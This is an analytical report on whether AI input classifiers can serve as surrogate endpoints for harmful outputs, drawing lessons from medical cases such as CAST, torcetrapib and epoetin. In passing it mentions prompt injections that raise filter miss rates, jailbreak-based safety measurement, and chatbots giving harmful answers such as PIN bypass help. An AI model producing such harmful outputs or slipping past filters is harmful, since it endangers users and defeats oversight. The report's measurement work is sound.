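# Input classifiers as surrogate endpoints for harmful AI outputs

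## What input risk measures and what it is asked to replace

An input classifier is a model that reads a request to an AI system, but not the response, and scores how harmful the request is. Companies that run chatbots and image generators put these classifiers in front of their main models to catch dangerous requests. The score takes little compute and is available before the main model responds, so people may be tempted to report it in place of the real concern, the harm in what the model goes on to do. Medical statisticians have studied this kind of substitution for decades and call the substitute a surrogate endpoint. Some drugs have improved a surrogate endpoint while raising mortality among the patients who took them.

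Suppose someone asks two chatbots how to figure out the PIN code to a phone. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) uses this question as an example of a prompt that IBM's family of risk detectors should mark as harmful. One chatbot declines, and the other explains how to get past the lock screen. An input classifier scores only the question, so input risk (the classifier's score, or the share of requests it flags) is the same for both chatbots. Only the second chatbot produces harmful output, meaning a response or action by the model that is itself harmful, whatever the user asked.

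OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports measurements of the same situation. OpenAI ran one set of 3,112 adversarial prompts through two modes of its image generator. The share of images that broke OpenAI's policy was 22.0% in the standard mode and 6.7% in the "thinking" mode, which OpenAI trained to turn such requests into safe ones.

An innocent request can also get a harmful answer. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta released in December 2023, was designed to treat prompt classification and response classification as separate tasks. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) said they believed they were the first to do this, and noted that the moderation tools then available did not separate the risk a user poses from the risk the AI poses. In their example, a user asks the harmless question of how to buy a tiger in America, and a chatbot suggests stealing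 one from a zoo.

Their training data holds many more such pairs. Expert red-teamers labelled 13,997 prompts together with a response to each, and marked 6,769 of the prompts and 7,447 of the responses as unsafe. Unsafe responses outnumber unsafe prompts by 678, so at least 678 safe prompts must have drawn an unsafe response. The real figure is probably higher, because the team generated refusals on purpose and many of those will have turned an unsafe prompt into a safe pair. (For the same reason the data say nothing about how often a deployed model would do this.)

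This report borrows four terms from medicine. The true endpoint is the outcome that decision-makers want to affect, which here is harmful output. An intervention is a change they want to evaluate, such as a new model, filter or rule for users, and it corresponds to the treatment in a drug trial. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that people use in place of the true endpoint to judge whether an intervention works. A risk marker predicts who or what will have the outcome, but doesn't show how an intervention affects that outcome. For example, grey hair is a risk marker for dying within ten years, but dyeing it doesn't help a person live longer.

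Input risk may well be a decent risk marker, since questions about breaking into phones surely lead to more harmful answers than questions about soup. But in the two-chatbot example, the intervention is replacing one model with the other, and this did not change input risk.

Harmful output is itself a proxy for harm in the world. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and argue that validity declines along chains of proxies, so halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm. Input risk is one step further from harm because it is a proxy for harmful output.

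### Counting hits and misses

To measure how well a classifier's flags match harmful outputs, we need a judge, which is a person or model that labels the outputs. The invented counts below cover 10,000 requests whose outputs a judge has labelled.

| | Harmful output | Safe output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged request | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Unflagged request | 20 | 9,580 | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

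The base rate is the share of all cases that have the outcome, here 1%. Recall is the share of harmful outputs whose requests the classifier flagged, here 80 out of 100. The 20 it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged requests that led to harmful outputs, here 80 out of 400, or 20%. The other 320 are false positives. Specificity is the share of safe cases that the classifier let through, here 96.8%.

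Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is useful when the outcome is rare, because raw agreement can then be high by chance. Flags and outcomes in the table agree in 96.6% of cases, but chance alone would give 95.1%, so kappa is only 0.31.

Two other measures use the raw scores instead of a yes-or-no flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one; guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the flagging threshold changes. Guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the base rate, 0.01 here, so when harmful cases are rare, a low AUPRC can show that false alarms far outnumber correct flags even if AUROC is high.

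All of these measures depend on what counts as a hit. Recall against requests labelled malicious is a different quantity from recall against harmful outputs. OpenAI's image data show how much this can matter. In standard mode, the prompt-level classifier caught 529 of the 685 images that broke policy, a recall of 77.2%. In thinking mode, it caught 222 of 464, or 47.8%. OpenAI describes one safety stack for both modes and used the same prompts, repeating them in thinking mode to collect enough bad images, so the main difference was the model behind the classifier. A plausible reason for the lower recall is that thinking mode handled the blatant requests safely, so most of the remaining bad images came from subtle ones. The classifier's precision is unknown because OpenAI doesn't report how many acceptable images came from flagged prompts.

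### Blocking, reviewing and judging safety

An input classifier can do three quite different jobs, and only one of them makes it a surrogate endpoint.

An input classifier can block requests. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers broad enough to stop almost all biology questions. These classifiers also look for harmful outputs, so they are not purely input classifiers. When one fires, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. As a safety margin, Anthropic knowingly blocks some requests that are very likely benign, because missing a harmful one in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic also runs such checks on every user request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and they cover files, memory and web search results as well as what the user typed. A blocking classifier is itself an intervention, and the way to judge it is by its effect on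 the true endpoint.

It can also pick out conversations for review. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to find people who misuse its image models for biological harm, and suspends some of their accounts. A risk marker is good enough for this work, which requires no assumptions about the effects of interventions. With the counts in the table, a reviewer who reads the 400 flagged conversations finds 80 harmful outputs, compared with an expected four in 400 conversations chosen at random.

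The third use of input risk is to judge safety. Someone compares two models, filters or months, sees that input risk is lower in one, and concludes that it is safer. This treats input risk as a surrogate endpoint, which needs much stronger support than the other two uses.

A measure of traffic can come to be used as a measure of safety without anyone deciding that it should be. Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* describes a dashboard that shows customers how many requests the content filter blocked and at what rate, so that they can follow "trends of harmful requests from users". Microsoft's wider list of monitoring metrics includes "Blocked Volume" and "Harmful Volume Detected" under content safety. These metrics are unobjectionable as descriptions of traffic, but a manager who reads a falling block rate as proof that the product has become safer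 is using them as a surrogate.

A fall in flagged requests can be badly misread as a fall in risk. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. The drop came from Anthropic moving the classifier's boundary, not from any change in the questions people ask about biology. Anthropic correctly presents it as a fall in false positives, but on a chart of flagged requests with no caption, it would look like a large improvement in safety.

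### Input-level numbers reported as safety results

Some researchers do put an input-level number in the place of the outcome, and a recent example comes from work on guardrails. A guardrail in this setting is a general-purpose language model that a system prompt, its standing instructions, turns into a filter with two verdicts, block or allow. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, search for the best such prompt. Each query x carries a label y, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, and f(p, x) is the verdict under prompt p, with 1 for block and 0 for pass. They define two quantities:

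- safety risk, R(p) = Pr(f(p, x) = 0 | y = 1), the share of malicious queries that pass;
- utility, U(p) = Pr(f(p, x) = 0 | y = 0), the share of benign queries that pass.

The method aims to find the prompt with the highest utility among those whose safety risk stays below a chosen level α, with a statistical guarantee. It counts the missed attacks in a held-out set and computes an exact upper confidence bound on the miss rate. If a single candidate prompt misses none of 300 attacks, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. With 20 candidates, the method corrects for the greater chance that one does well by luck, which roughly doubles the bound for a prompt with no misses.

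The statistics are careful, but neither definition takes the protected model's answers into account. If the guardrail misses an attack that the model would have refused anyway, safety risk goes up even though no harm results. The question about buying a tiger is labelled benign, so it would count towards utility even if the model advised stealing one. This is a sensible target for someone building a filter, and Jawad and colleagues write only that a missed request *can* expose the system to an attack. But the name "safety risk" could lead readers to mistake the miss rate of one component for the risk of the whole system.

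Developers have done something similar. Among its evaluations of malicious use, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports the false negative rate of an input filter on requests for restricted knowledge. The rate was 0.03 for biology and 0.00 for chemistry, and rose to 0.20 and 0.12 when the requests included a prompt injection (text written to subvert the filter). xAI also reports that the model itself answers harmful requests in general 7% of the time in one configuration and 5% in the other. The filter results therefore supplement an outcome measure, but they are the only safeguard results that xAI reports separately for restricted biology and chemistry.

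This surrogate has a mechanical link to the true endpoint, at least on one side, because a request that the filter rejects gets no answer and so cannot produce a harmful one. Whether the other requests produce harmful answers depends on the model. With an injection, 20% of biology requests get past the filter. If the model refuses nineteen out of twenty of those, 1% of the original requests end in a harmful answer; if it answers them all, 20% do. The filter's false negative rate is 20% in both cases, so it is best read as an upper bound on the share of requests that end in a harmful answer.

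xAI has since moved away from the practice. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the sentence that the filter refuses almost all direct requests survives, without the numbers. By August, in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company only describes its input filters and gives results as compliance and refusal. One of these compares five models on a shared set of harmful and dual-use hacking requests, each model with its provider's usual safeguards, and finds compliance between 6.9% and 35.7%. OpenAI has gone the same way with images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* sorts the results for three models on one fixed set of adversarial prompts by what the user ends up seeing: an unsafe image got through in 1.09%, 1.41% and 1.64% of cases. None of those differences is statistically significant, but on a fixed set of prompts a pure input score could not have differed at all.

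California's legislature went in the opposite direction. SB 243, the state's law on companion chatbots, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued. The report may include only that count and the operator's protocols (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22603*, 2026). An earlier draft, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required two counts: how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts in users, and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. The enacted law omits the count of what the chatbot did, and the referrals it does count are triggered by users' messages. The law does not specify whether a higher number is good or bad, and it's hard to see how it could.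 A rise might mean more users in distress, a more sensitive detector, or an operator that has started to take the duty seriously.

Input risk is easy to confuse with another substitute that also avoids reading answers. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rates a model's safety without letting it generate any text. The method feeds the model ordinary prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training), stops just before it would reply, and records the activations in its hidden layers. It then fits a simple geometric subspace to the activations from ordinary prompts, measures the angles at which each sequence turns away from that subspace, and computes how far the distributions of angles differ between ordinary prompts and jailbreaks. The two distributions differ more in better-aligned variants of a model. Across more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies, the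 resulting rankings agreed closely with those from conventional red-teaming, in which testers attack a model and judge its answers, and cost under 1% as much to produce.

This measure is a surrogate endpoint because it stands in for harmful answers when people compare models. Unlike input risk, it uses the activations of the model under test, so the two chatbots with the phone question could get different scores. Lin and colleagues also checked it against each model's outputs, and a count of flagged requests alone lacks that kind of evidence.

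### Why people want a surrogate

Harmful outputs are rare. When Padhi and colleagues searched for difficult examples to label, an early version of their detector marked only 409 of 11,000 assistant messages from a dataset collected to study harmlessness as unsafe. The rate is far lower in ordinary traffic. Yu and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real chat logs. For hateful or toxic content and Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, that is 4.9% times 0.14%, or about 7 in 100,000 queries. The estimate is rough because it counts every failure to refuse as harmful and assumes that the refusal rate on a benchmark holds for real users.

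Rates this low require very large experiments. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power), showing that an intervention halves a rate of 7 in 100,000 takes around 670,000 labelled answers in each arm. Showing that it halves the rate of hateful requests, which is 1.4 per thousand, takes around 34,000 requests in each arm, and a small classifier can score those at almost no cost.

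Labelling also takes a lot of work. Padhi and colleagues had three people independently label each of the 7,000 prompt-response pairs in their first batch, which makes 21,000 readings. Automated judges reduce the human work but still require computation. OpenAI judges each generated image by the consensus of ten gradings from a grader that reasons at length, so a run of 3,112 images requires about 31,000 gradings. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that the company's open safety classifier, which reasons from a written policy, can take a lot of time and computation.

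Sometimes there is no answer to label. A team that has just finished training a model may want a verdict the same day, and Lin and colleagues cite slow feedback from red-teaming as a reason for their method. A guardrail developer has to choose a system prompt before launch, when there are no real user inputs yet, and the filter may later be used with models that don't exist yet.

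## Drugs that improved a biomarker and raised mortality

Cardiologists in the 1980s had similar reasons to want a surrogate. Sudden death is uncommon enough, even among people who have had a heart attack, that a trial needs thousands of patients and several years to show that a drug prevents it. Extra heartbeats are much easier to study because a portable recorder can count them within a day. They are a biomarker, a measurable sign of the body's condition. Doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them, expecting this to reduce deaths. When researchers ran a trial with deaths as the outcome, about twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo.

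### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

These extra beats start too early, in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Heart attack survivors with frequent early beats die at about four times the rate of other survivors, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very well, and regulators had approved both for serious arrhythmias (heart rhythm disturbances). Doctors also gave them to patients with mild symptoms or none. By 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two, according to a manufacturers' estimate quoted in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

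Earlier trials had not shown that such drugs reduced deaths. But the benefit seemed so obvious that many doctors thought giving some patients a placebo would be unethical, as the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Those who doubted the benefit won the argument, and the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a trial.

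A pilot study of 500 patients confirmed that encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, suppressed the beats, and found no major toxicity. The full trial of the three drugs, known as CAST, started enrolling in June 1987. Patients needed at least six early beats an hour on a recording of 18 hours or more, according to an official summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. They also needed a low ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. The limit was 0.55 for patients who'd had their heart attack in the past 90 days and 0.40 for the rest.

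The investigators then tried the drugs on each patient, with no placebo and no blinding. Patients stayed in the trial only if a drug cut their early beats by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. They left if they could not tolerate the drugs or if their arrhythmia got worse. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase and 1,727 (75%) had passed it. The investigators randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo.

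This design favored the surrogate because a drug had already suppressed early beats in everyone compared, including the placebo group. If suppression prevented sudden death, it should have done so in these patients.

The investigators had planned a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for a benefit. The independent board that monitored the interim results asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a warning boundary for harm, which its members did not expect to need.

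In September 1988 the board saw figures for the first 1,147 patients, which showed 3 sudden deaths on Drug X and 19 on Drug Y. The board did not know which was the placebo, and only about 5% of the expected deaths had occurred, so it decided to wait. Clinics had also been slow to report deaths. A later search brought the September totals to 10 and 22, which would not have crossed the boundary for harm.

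By late January the gap had widened. In March the board learned which group was which and asked for a check of the treatment codes. In April, when about 15% of the expected events had occurred, it recommended dropping encainide and flecainide from the trial. The board kept moricizine because few patients were taking it and its results so far were slightly favourable.

The investigators published results twice. The later figures include events that clinics had not yet reported in 1989.

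| | 1989, drug | 1989, placebo | 1991, drug | 1991, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 | 755 | 743 |
| Death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 56 (7.4%) | 25 (3.4%) |
| Death or cardiac arrest from any cause | not given | not given | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

In the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs multiplied the risk of death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia by 3.6 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.5) and the risk of death from any cause by 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5). Secondary accounts of the final results are often slightly wrong. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, reports 63 deaths with the drugs and 26 without, but the breakdown that DeMets and Friedman reproduce shows that eight of these patients were resuscitated after a cardiac arrest. Excluding them leaves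 56 deaths against 25, or about 2.2 times the death rate, so the common statement that the drugs tripled mortality is too high. There were still about four extra deaths for every hundred patients over an average of ten months.

The trial may have missed some of the harm, because it randomised patients only after a first phase in which all of them took a drug. Deaths in that phase looked higher than expected, but without a placebo group nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused them. When the investigators continued the trial with moricizine alone, as CAST-II, they randomised patients at the start of the two-week trial run. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo. Among patients who went on to long-term treatment there was no clear difference, with 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, according to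 the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). The board stopped CAST-II in July 1991. If encainide and flecainide also killed patients in the first days of treatment, those deaths are not in the table.

Nobody has established exactly how the drugs killed. Maloney suggested that they might turn harmless early beats into a lethal rhythm, or leave the heart more prone to one when its blood supply fails. Some later findings fit this. Besides the deaths from arrhythmia, 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues, in *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, reported increased risk after non-Q-wave heart attacks, which often leave muscle alive but short of blood.

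### Torcetrapib and epoetin

People with low levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have more heart attacks, even when a statin has already lowered their LDL, the "bad" cholesterol. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported the results of ILLUMINATE, the trial that tested whether raising HDL this way prevents heart attacks and strokes.

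About 15,000 people took part, 82% with cardiovascular disease and the rest with diabetes. All took atorvastatin, a statin, and had LDL below 100 mg/dL. The investigators randomly assigned them to add either torcetrapib or a placebo. After a year, mean HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72%, as NEJM Journal Watch reported. Pfizer halted the trial when an interim analysis found 82 deaths among people taking both drugs and 51 among those taking atorvastatin alone, according to the medical news publisher MDedge. The groups were roughly equal in size, so the death rates were about 1.1% and 0.7%.

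It was harder to blame this result on a poor choice of biomarker, because torcetrapib also lowered LDL, and statin trials had already linked lower LDL to longer survival. HDL rose and LDL fell, as intended, but deaths, heart attacks and strokes all increased.

The third case concerns anaemia in people with kidney failure. Damaged kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, and epoetin replaces it. Doctors monitor treatment by measuring haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. In the 1990s researchers randomly assigned patients to a standard dose, which brings haematocrit only part of the way back to normal, or to a higher dose meant to bring it all the way.

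The biostatistician Thomas Fleming described the result in a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Within each group, every ten extra points of haematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly ten points more than the standard dose, so going by the biomarker, there should have been at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher with the high dose. The increase could have been due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for deaths and first heart attacks together ran from 10% fewer to 90% more. But even a 10% reduction would be well short of the benefit expected from the biomarker.

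Haematocrit predicted survival in both groups but was a misleading guide to the dose, probably because the patients with a high haematocrit in either group were healthier to begin with. Healthier patients respond better to epoetin and also live longer. A larger dose can raise a sick patient's haematocrit to a healthy patient's level without making the heart healthy. An analyst who studied only one of the groups, however large, would have seen a strong and reassuring correlation between haematocrit and survival.

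In the ACCORD trial in type 2 diabetes, which Fleming cites, an aggressive attempt to lower a standard measure of blood sugar to normal also increased mortality.

### How a surrogate can fail

In a 1996 paper, Fleming and David DeMets, another biostatistician, described four ways a surrogate can fail, and Fleming went through them again in his Institute of Medicine talk.

A biomarker may predict an outcome without being one of its causes. Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to pass on the virus if they have a high count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Giving them interleukin-2 late in pregnancy raises the count but doesn't prevent transmission, because the count doesn't determine whether the baby becomes infected.

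A biomarker can also lie on only one of several causal paths to the outcome. Some hospital patients carry antibiotic-resistant enterococci in the gut and risk a bloodstream infection from them. Researchers considered judging drugs by whether they cleared the bacteria from the gut, which would require far fewer patients than counting infections. But the bacteria also live on the skin, so a drug could clear the gut and leave much of the infection risk. Judging the drug by gut clearance would then overestimate its benefit to patients.

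Relying on a biomarker can also lead researchers to reject a good drug, if the drug works through a path that the biomarker doesn't measure. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers considered testing gamma-interferon by whether it improved bacterial killing, but ran a trial that counted infections as well. Infections fell by 70%, while bacterial killing did not change. A trial that measured only bacterial killing would have rejected a very good drug. Beta blockers may be a milder example, since Maloney notes that they improved survival after a heart attack for reasons apparently unrelated to early beats.

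Finally, a drug can affect the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the disease process the biomarker reflects. Fleming gives CAST as an example. He also attributes the deaths in the epoetin trial to such side effects, probably including blood clots, and gives a similar explanation for torcetrapib, which raised blood pressure.

It makes sense that the harmful drugs in all three cases fall into this last group. If a biomarker is off the causal path, changing it should do nothing. If it covers one of several paths, improving it should still help, but less than expected. A drug that improves a biomarker and kills more patients must do damage that the biomarker doesn't reflect. Statisticians call this combination the surrogate paradox.

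But more than one of these failures can occur at once, and they are hard to distinguish in a trial. In CAST, early beats might have been only a sign of damaged heart muscle, in which case suppressing them did no good and the drugs' toxicity accounts for the whole result. Or suppression might have saved some patients while toxicity killed more. Either explanation could produce the same death counts, because a trial measures only the net effect. DeMets and Friedman leave this open, writing that suppression may matter but is clearly not sufficient.

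The investigators suggested that torcetrapib did harm by raising aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, or that blocking CETP is itself harmful. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) describes the cause as not conclusively known. If aldosterone was to blame, a CETP blocker that doesn't raise it might still work, but if the harm came from blocking CETP, the whole class of drugs is suspect.

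The way a surrogate is measured can also make it misleading. Cancer trials often use progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. In a breast cancer trial called BOLERO-2, the drug everolimus lengthened this by 6.5 months without improving overall survival. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* gives one possible explanation, which is that more patients on everolimus dropped out of the measurement. If side effects cause the frailest patients to drop out, and their cancers may also be the most aggressive, the remaining patients' results make the drug look better than it is.

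### Surrogates that have worked

Blood pressure has been a good surrogate. In a large body of trials of drugs for high blood pressure, the size of the fall in pressure accurately predicted the size of the clinical benefit. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming use it as a model of how to validate a surrogate in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, although two of the three wrote the 1996 critique.

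Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, is also a good surrogate in some patients. If a treatment keeps the virus undetectable for a year in people whose immune systems are already badly damaged, Fleming considers that a fairly reliable sign that it will prevent AIDS-related illness and death. He is less sure that viral load predicts the long-term prospects of recently infected people.

Recurrence has also worked as a surrogate for survival in colon cancer. After surgery, many patients receive chemotherapy to kill any remaining cancer cells. An analysis of 18 randomised trials found that treatments improved survival in proportion to how well they prevented or delayed recurrence. But Fleming notes that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". Recurrence comes late and is already close to death from the disease, so using it in place of survival saves only a modest amount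 of time.

These successes don't transfer automatically to new drugs. DeMets and colleagues discuss a review of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack cancer. The drugs' effects on tumour shrinkage correlated only modestly with their effects on survival (0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89), and the correlation for progression-free survival was weaker, at 0.42. Shrinkage is still a tempting surrogate, because patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours do not. How well a surrogate works also depends on the type of cancer. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that wants faster drug development, reports that progression-free survival predicts overall survival very well in advanced colorectal cancer and poorly in breast cancer.

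Cholesterol is the most worrying example because it had passed a fairly demanding test. Fleming agreed that evidence from many kinds of treatment would make a surrogate more trustworthy, but noted that lipids seemed to have such evidence until torcetrapib.

Many surrogates in current use have much less evidence to support them. *Proxy Praxis* cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers from trials in chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) comparing treatments' effects on the marker with their effects on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations between the two.

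There is still a serious case for surrogates, because patients also die while researchers wait for better evidence. Suppose a disease kills 10% of its 100,000 patients each year and a new drug would cut this to 8%. Each year of delay leads to 2,000 avoidable deaths. If the surrogate is wrong and the drug raises mortality to 12%, each year of use causes 2,000 extra deaths. Because these numbers are equal, approving the drug early prevents more deaths than it causes on average if the surrogate is right more than half the time. The case for early approval is stronger if later trials can quickly show which drugs are harmful so that they can be withdrawn.

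Delay also affects which drugs companies try to develop. *Proxy Praxis* cites a 2015 study of private research spending on blood cancers and solid tumours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on short-term surrogates for 92% of approvals for blood cancers and 53% for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more investment. The study estimated that each year cut from the time to market raises research spending by 7% to 23%. If this is right, requiring survival data prevents some treatments from being developed, a harm that trials cannot record.

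Surrogates can take a long time to validate even when the data already exist. Bone density is routinely measured in osteoporosis, and decades of trials had already recorded it when a project to formally qualify it as a surrogate began in 2013. The FDA accepted it in December 2025.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA created its accelerated approval programme in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, when many patients could not wait for trials that counted deaths. The programme covers serious conditions that lack good treatments. A company can get approval by showing an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, which is a lower standard than the FDA sets for a validated surrogate such as blood pressure. The company must then run a confirmatory trial that measures whether patients live longer, or feel or function better. If that trial fails, the FDA may withdraw its approval.

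This compromise is sensible in principle, because patients get early access and the drug must still be tested against the true endpoint. In practice, that later confirmation has been weak. A 2024 study in *JAMA* followed up 46 cancer uses that the FDA had approved in this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, at least nine of them without such evidence, and it often accepted another surrogate in the confirmatory trial. Ten approvals had been withdrawn and seven were still unresolved. The lack of a demonstrated benefit doesn't prove that a drug is useless, because some trials are late or too small. But for more than half of these uses, patients had spent years taking a drug with no demonstrated effect on how long or how well they lived.

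Drugs whose confirmatory trials were running before approval reached a final decision sooner, whether full approval or withdrawal. Trials that start after approval can also have trouble recruiting, since patients have little reason to risk a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

The programme's most notorious approval was of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021. It clears amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that are a mark of the disease. Several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid does not reliably slow mental decline, but the FDA decided it was reasonably likely to help. Three of the agency's outside advisers resigned in protest. The drug cost $56,000 a year, Medicare restricted coverage, and the manufacturer later took it off the market.

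Relying on a surrogate can also make it harder for regulators to deal with a side effect that appears later. Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, won accelerated approval because it reduced relapses within a year. Doctors then found that it increased the risk of a rare and serious brain infection. To decide whether the drug was still worth taking, they needed to know how much disability it prevented, which the early trials had not measured. Fleming argues that they would have been much more confident in continuing to use it if there had been evidence that it delayed patients' need for a cane or a wheelchair.

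## How well input risk predicts harmful answers

Statisticians call the link between haematocrit and survival in the epoetin trial an individual-level association, meaning how well a measurement predicts the outcome from one case to the next. This association is enough to make a measurement a risk marker, but a surrogate endpoint needs more. To measure it for input risk, researchers have to label prompts and responses separately, then count how often harmful responses follow harmful prompts.

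Three teams published data of this kind in 2026, and their main results seem to conflict. One found that prompt labels and response labels agree only about half the time, while another predicted harmful responses almost perfectly before the model started writing. Comparing the counts resolves most of the conflict, because the teams measured different things.

### Low agreement from a strong risk marker

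The largest dataset comes from Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They took 6,000 prompts that four public collections had labelled malicious or benign, and sent them all to seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then labelled the responses. They dropped 56 prompt-response pairs on which the judge gave no clear verdict, leaving 41,944.

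Sources had labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but the judge marked only 3.66% of the responses harmful. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of prompt-response pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness of a prompt doesn't determine whether the interaction is safe.

That's correct, but it would be a mistake to infer that the prompt label carries little information. The published totals are enough to rebuild the two-by-two table. Let N be the number of pairs, M the number with a malicious prompt, H the number with a harmful response, and a the number with both. The labels agree on the a pairs that are malicious and harmful and on the N − M − H + a pairs that are neither, so

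agreement = (N − M − H + 2a) / N.

Solving for a gives the following table. Its values are calculated from the published totals, assuming the 56 dropped pairs were spread evenly over the prompts.

| | Harmful response | Safe response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt | 1,486 | 20,730 | 22,216 |
| Benign prompt | 49 | 19,679 | 19,728 |
| Total | 1,535 | 40,409 | 41,944 |

Depending on where the dropped pairs really fell, the 49 could be anything from about 33 to 63.

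About 6.7% of responses to malicious prompts were harmful, roughly 27 times the 0.25% rate for benign prompts. Nearly 97% of the harmful responses followed a malicious prompt. By these figures, the prompt label is a strong risk marker.

Agreement is low because malicious prompts are common in this dataset and harmful responses are rare. Even if every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt, the labels would have agreed on only 50.7% of pairs, and kappa would have been 0.065. The observed values are close to these maximums. Similarly, most smokers never get lung cancer, so smoking status would be a very poor substitute for a diagnosis, but smoking is still one of the strongest risk markers in medicine.

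Human labels show the same pattern. Two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs, a sample with a far higher share of harmful responses than the full dataset. The same kind of calculation shows that malicious prompts preceded 147 of the 161 responses that one annotator marked harmful, and 99 of the 103 that the other marked harmful.

Most of the 20,730 safe responses to malicious prompts can also be explained easily. A model can refuse, or it can engage with the request and warn the user about the law. *Safe responses matter* (2026) illustrates the second case for models that accept images as well as text. A filter that blocks based on the prompt stops these harmless exchanges along with the harmful ones.

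There are reasons to distrust the ratio of 27, though. Mishra and colleagues count a response as harmful only if it complies with a malicious intent. If someone innocently asks how to buy a tiger and a chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, the response would probably count as safe. This definition excludes almost all harm from innocent prompts, so much of the 97% follows from the definition itself. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a classifier for responses, bases the label on the response alone, because an overly compliant model can produce harmful content from an innocuous request. Showing an AI judge the prompt may also bias its label. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), harmful prompts made a leading safety classifier more likely to flag the response, whether or not the response was harmful.

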